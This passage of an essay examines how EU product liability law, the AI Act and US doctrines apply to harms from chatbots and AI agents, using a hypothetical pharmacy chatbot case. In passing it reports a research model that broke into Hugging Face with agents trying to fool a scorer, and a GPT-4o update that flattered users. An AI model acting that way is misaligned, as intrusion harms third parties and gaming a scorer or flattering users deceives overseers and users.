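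Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, after OpenAI had introduced its parental controls and age estimates. His father alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when Mathias wrote about suicide. OpenAI could establish from its records whether the system had classed him as a minor and which safeguards were active. His death raises doubts about the parental controls in particular, because parents who aren't worried about the technology have little reason to link an account, and the father told reporters that the family had not been worried.

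## Liability when the cause cannot be proved: the European Union's product liability directive

The families suing OpenAI in California have to prove what made ChatGPT's replies harmful and that those replies led to a death. People injured by software will soon need to prove less under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). The maker of a defective product must pay for the injuries it causes, even if the maker was careful. If the claimant can't prove that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, the court must sometimes presume so.

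Each of the EU's 27 member states must write the directive's rules into its own law by 9 December 2026. The directive replaces one from 1985 that left it unclear whether software counted as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which left products launched on the 9th under neither the old rules nor the new ones. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the date.

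A chatbot launched years ago can come under the new rules, because the law treats a substantially modified product as a new one. An update generally counts as substantial if it changes the product's performance or purpose in a way the maker didn't foresee in its original risk assessment, and creates or increases a danger. The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users is the kind that might qualify.

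### Who can claim, for what, and from whom

Only individuals can claim (Article 5), although heirs and insurers can take over a claim. Article 6 covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for work. If an agent permanently deletes someone's family photos, the agent's maker may have to pay compensation, but a company whose database it wipes cannot claim under the directive. Hugging Face therefore could not have used the directive to claim against OpenAI. Financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are not covered on their own, so the directive would not cover Moffatt's air fare or the damage to Walters's reputation either.

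Under Article 8, manufacturers are liable, including companies that sell somebody else's product under their own name. A pharmacy that puts its brand on a chatbot is the chatbot's manufacturer, and the developer of the underlying language model is the manufacturer of a component. If the model is defective, the customer can sue either the pharmacy or the developer for the whole amount. If the developer is outside the EU, the customer can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in Europe. No contract or terms of use can remove these rights.

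Article 2 exempts free, open-source software that is not supplied commercially. A company that builds an exempt AI model into a commercial chatbot is still liable for the model's defects.

### What makes software defective

Under Article 7 of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the preamble, the test is what the public at large may expect, and a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. This rule on warnings would weaken the disclaimers that helped OpenAI defeat Walters. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, particularly by children. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm.

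A later, better version doesn't by itself prove that the earlier one was defective. A court can take a recall into account, but a recall doesn't create a presumption of a defect, so a company can roll back a bad update without conceding liability.

The hardest question about chatbots is whether their bad advice counts as a product. According to the preamble, AI systems are products but information is not. In *VI v KRONE* (2021), under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column in which the author mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was not an inherent characteristic of the printed paper.

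A chatbot's maker could argue that the chatbot's answers are information too. That seems the weaker reading, because a newspaper carries words that somebody else composed, whereas a chatbot's software is made to compose the words itself. But no court has decided the point under the new directive, and companies have good reason to raise it.

### Disclosure and presumptions

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them (Article 10(1)), but the directive lightens that burden in several ways.

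*Disclosure (Article 9).* Once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can require the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and can order the company to present technical material in an understandable form. The company may also have to compile data it already holds into a new document, such as a count of how often similar questions got dangerous answers. The law firm Covington (2025) notes that Denmark's draft law expressly allows courts to order this, while Finland's would let courts decide only how a company presents existing evidence.

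*Presumption of a defect (Article 10(2)).* The court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The company fails to disclose relevant evidence as required.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage. A missing logging function counts, if the law required one.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use. The preamble's example is a glass bottle that explodes.

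The rule on obvious malfunctions may not help claimants much with language models. A Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer is an obvious malfunction but rarely injures anyone. A fluent wrong answer about medicines can put someone in hospital, but it looks like a correct one. A court could still call the mistake obvious because a pharmacist would spot it immediately. However, the preamble justifies the rule by cases in which nobody disputes the defect, so courts may apply it narrowly.

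Under Article 10(3), the court must presume a causal link between the defect and the damage if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically goes with that defect.

Article 10(4), on excessive difficulty, is the most important rule for AI. It applies if, even after disclosure, technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the defect, the causal link or both. If the claimant shows that the missing element is likely, the court must presume it. The preamble mentions machine learning and cases where proof would require the claimant to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant doesn't have to explain why the system is hard to understand.

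The directive doesn't define "likely", and the rule will help more in some countries than others. German courts normally require near-certainty, so a fault that was at least 67% likely to have caused a harmful reply would ordinarily not be enough there, but it might satisfy Article 10(4). Irish courts already accept what is more likely than not, so the rule may change little in Ireland.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions (Article 10(5)).

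### The maker's defences

A manufacturer normally escapes liability under Article 11 if it shows that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. This defence doesn't apply if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. The directive treats a manufacturer that can still send out updates as being in control. A company that released a faulty update like xAI's in July 2025 therefore couldn't escape liability by showing that its chatbot was safe at launch. A manufacturer isn't responsible, though, if the owner failed to install a safety update that the manufacturer supplied.

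The *development risk defence* protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a manufacturer cannot rely on its own ignorance. For software, the relevant time includes the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 1995 that the defence didn't apply merely because nobody could find the hairline crack in a particular bottle of mineral water, which had exploded. The industry already knew that bottles could have such cracks. Developers likewise know that language models invent medical advice, so the defence should usually fail for an error of that kind, even if no test could have predicted the particular wrong answer. It might succeed for a type of behaviour that nobody had seen before.

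Countries can opt out of this defence. According to Covington, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and several others plan to keep it, while Finland will continue to exclude it.

A court can reduce the award if the injured person was also at fault, but not because a third party contributed to the damage (Article 13). Claimants generally have three years to bring a claim from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and whom to sue. The right to compensation usually ends ten years after the product went on the market.

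### A harmful answer, missing logs and no replay

Suppose the pharmacy launches its chatbot in Germany in January 2027, and the customer on warfarin is hospitalised after following its advice. The pharmacy's log contains her question and the time, but not the model version or the leaflet the software looked up. The developer deleted its copy after 30 days. Engineers ask the same question 3,000 times and never get the dangerous answer.

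| Step | Who has to prove it | What happens in this case |
|---|---|---|
| A plausible claim (Article 9) | Customer | Her screenshot and hospital records are probably enough |
| Disclosure (Article 9) | Companies hand over what they have | The partial log, the leaflet's history, test results and similar complaints |
| Defect (Article 10) | Customer, unless the court presumes it | She argues obvious malfunction, or excessive difficulty plus a likely defect |
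| Causal link (Article 10) | Customer, unless the court presumes it | Bleeding is a typical result of this advice |
| Damage (Article 6) | Customer | Medical bills, lost wages and, in Germany, pain and suffering |
| Rebuttal and defences (Articles 10 and 11) | Companies | They need evidence for another explanation |

She doesn't automatically win the case if the logs are missing. Article 9 covers evidence that a company has at its disposal, and the developer no longer has the deleted logs. The rule on mandatory safety requirements doesn't help her either if no law required this chatbot to keep logs in January 2027. A company that recorded nothing could therefore be better off at this step than one that kept logs and refused to hand them over.

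Her best option is Article 10(4). The gaps in the logs and the failed replay help to show that proof is excessively difficult. She must still show that a defect is likely, and her screenshot, complaints from other customers and the dangerous advice itself are all evidence of one. If the court then treats the defect as established, Article 10(3) should allow it to presume the causal link.

The companies could try to rebut this with the 3,000 clean runs, but those runs show at most that the dangerous answer is rare, not that she never received it. A low rate could support an argument that the chatbot is as safe as people are entitled to expect, though that argument is hard to win for a product that advises thousands of people on medicines.

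Ruling out one suspected cause isn't enough either. If the chatbot performs equally well with the old and new leaflets, the new leaflet probably wasn't the cause, but the customer never had to name a specific fault. The companies need evidence about her own case. The surviving part of the log might show that she never mentioned warfarin, or that the chatbot had warned her earlier in the conversation. Sales records might show that she had bought ibuprofen every month for two years. Her doctors might find that the bleeding had another source.

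When an investigation does find the technical cause, that cause often determines which company pays. The developer is not liable if the model was defective only because of the pharmacy's design or instructions, such as a system prompt that required reassuring answers. If the defect was in the model itself, the customer can still recover full damages from the pharmacy, which then has to seek repayment from the developer. If a stranger planted the false claim on a web page, both companies may still have to pay, provided that a safe chatbot would not have repeated it.

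### Which countries have adopted it

Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from August, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law. Twelve more had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no visible progress.

Germany's parliament passed its law in the week of 8 October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). A Swedish parliamentary committee backed a bill on 19 November, but the bill's rules would start on 1 January 2027, more than three weeks after the directive's deadline (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

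The delays matter because a person generally can't rely on a directive in a suit against a private company until the country has put it into national law. Courts in countries that are late must interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as they can, and an injured person may be able to sue the government for the delay. Both routes are slower and less certain than a claim under a national law that implements the directive.

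National laws will also differ more than the directive was meant to allow. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording less demanding than "excessive difficulties", which would make the presumptions easier to obtain. The directive doesn't clearly permit this, so the Court of Justice may have to decide whether they can do it.

### The withdrawn AI liability directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI liability directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about *high-risk* AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It would also have created a presumption of causation. If a claimant showed that the defendant had breached a duty of care, that the breach had probably influenced the AI's output, and that the output had caused the damage, the court could have presumed that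 the breach caused the output.

That presumption covered only the technical part of causation. The pharmacy's customer would still have had to prove that she took the ibuprofen because of the answer. But the proposal covered losses that the product liability directive leaves out, such as those from discrimination by a hiring system, and it applied to deployers who are not manufacturers.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The incidents with AI agents in 2026 revived the idea. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps that the withdrawal left and the case for a new European law. The parties are divided, as *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October. Until they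 agree, a claim based on fault depends on each country's ordinary law, usually without a special presumption for AI.

### The American malfunction doctrine

American courts have long let claimants win some product cases without identifying the fault. Under the *malfunction doctrine*, a jury may infer that a defect caused the harm if the accident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and did not result solely from other causes. A typical case involves a new appliance that catches fire, destroying the evidence.

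The doctrine can apply to software. In 2013, a federal judge in California allowed a trial in a suit over a Toyota Camry that had allegedly accelerated by itself. The claimant's experts could not identify the exact software fault or a physical trace of it, but the judge decided that a jury could infer a defect from the rest of the evidence.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes a similar rule in negligence law for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The rule would apply if a model behaved in a way closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fell short of legitimate expectations of safety. The claimant could then reach a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless.

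| Rule | What the claimant shows | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Directive, Article 10(2)(c) | An obvious malfunction caused the damage | The court must presume a defect unless the company rebuts it |
| Directive, Article 10(4) | Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The court must presume what is missing unless the company rebuts it |
| American malfunction doctrine | An accident of a kind that defects usually cause, with no other sole cause | A jury may infer a defect |
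| Ramakrishnan's proposal | The model acted much like a wrongdoer, or clearly below legitimate expectations | A jury may find that the developer was careless |

Product liability already has such a rule, but Ramakrishnan argues that it fits badly when a company uses a model only internally or releases it as open source, which is one reason to use negligence. The research model that broke into Hugging Face was never for sale. Its conduct closely resembled a crime, so under the proposal Hugging Face could get a negligence claim to a jury even if OpenAI had published nothing about the alerts it missed. Ramakrishnan would also extend the developer's duty to some economic and emotional harm that resembles the result of serious human wrongdoing.

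The proposal assumes that very bad behaviour by a model is fairly good evidence of carelessness. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, raises the problem that reasonable care may not be able to eliminate the risk from AI agents. If careful developers also produce models that sometimes attack strangers' computers, an attack alone is weak evidence that a developer was careless, and a jury might punish a careful company. The inference is fairer if the company gets a real chance to show its tests, its monitoring and its response to warnings, since it holds almost all of that evidence. The jury would also have to be willing to clear a company whose model did something alarming.

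### Objections to presuming a defect

One objection to the directive is that a company may have to pay even though nobody has found anything wrong with its product. The argument for making it pay is that somebody has to bear an unexplained loss. The company chose a technology whose errors are hard to explain, decided how much to record, and can insure itself and spread the cost over its customers, while the patient can do very little of this. This is a good argument for strict liability when a product is defective, but it is less convincing when the product may not have caused the harm. Under a lower standard of proof, some companies will inevitably pay for such harm.

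The presumptions could also weaken the incentive to find the true cause. A company that expects to lose anyway has less reason to pay for an investigation, which may also uncover facts that help other claimants. Ramakrishnan warns more broadly that the threat of liability discourages developers from looking for new risks and disclosing them, although society relies on them to do both.

The directive partly addresses this. A company that hides a finding risks a presumption against it, and a company that wants to rebut a presumption, or to make its supplier pay, needs to know what happened. But these incentives apply only to evidence that already exists, and do little to make a developer run an experiment whose result it would rather not have. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability needs to be combined with regulation that lets the government or neutral experts check whether developers investigate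 properly.

Januschewsky, who builds software alone with an AI coding agent, argues that the directive matters more than the AI Act to small businesses that make their own software. A start-up that builds a chatbot on another developer's model is liable for the whole product, including the model, which it can't inspect. Its contract with that developer may limit what it can recover, and it can hardly afford thousands of reruns and an expert witness.

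Under Article 12, a manufacturer that uses a small company's software as a component can agree not to seek repayment from that company after a claim. Germany and Slovakia left this rule out of their drafts, Germany because it considers ordinary contract law sufficient. An injured person can still sue the small company directly, which is right, because the injury is no less serious when the company is small. Insurance and a complete log are likely to be more useful to such a company than any contract clause.

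### Legal duties to log, investigate and report

The directive doesn't require anyone to create evidence, and leaves that mainly to safety regulation. Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, and both the provider and the deployer must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The provider must report a *serious incident*, which includes a death or serious harm to health, once it finds a causal link with its system or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within ten days if somebody died and two if the incident seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. It must then investigate without delay.

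Most of this doesn't apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start in August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as hiring, education and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that are already regulated, such as medical devices. The reporting duty covers only high-risk systems, so in practice it starts on the same dates.

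A pharmacy chatbot might be high-risk under the AI Act if it counts as a medical device that needs outside approval, but not just because its advice can be dangerous. The high-risk rules would then apply to it only from August 2028, so until that date a claimant would struggle to argue that missing logs breach the Act. Even after that, the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short compared with the three years she has to sue.

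Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents, and the Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. The most specific rule on causes is in the code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. A signatory's report should include a *root-cause analysis*, covering the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, such as the inputs and any safeguards that failed. The first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The company updates it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, sends a final report within 60 days after that, and keeps its records for at least five years.

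American state laws ask for less about causes.

| Rule | In force | Deadline for a report | Analysis of the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | 2 to 15 days | The provider must investigate |
| EU code of practice | August 2025 | 2 to 15 days | Root-cause analysis |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | A short description of the incident |
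| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | A short description of the incident |

California's SB 53 covers developers of frontier models and a narrow list of incidents, which includes injuries from stolen model weights or from loss of control over a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A chatbot's bad advice to one patient would not qualify. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably count only if the agents' attempts to fool the scorer amounted to that kind of deception. The RAISE Act closely follows SB 53 but gives developers much less time to report incidents.

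Of these rules, only the code of practice might therefore produce a written explanation of the pharmacy case before 2028, if the chatbot runs on one of the largest models and the developer learns of the injury. The report goes to the Commission's AI Office, not to the customer. But the developer keeps a copy, and the customer could ask the court to order its disclosure under Article 9. Companies may also find it harder to keep their analysis confidential in Europe than in the United States because, as Reed Smith warns, communications with in-house lawyers are not privileged in many member states.
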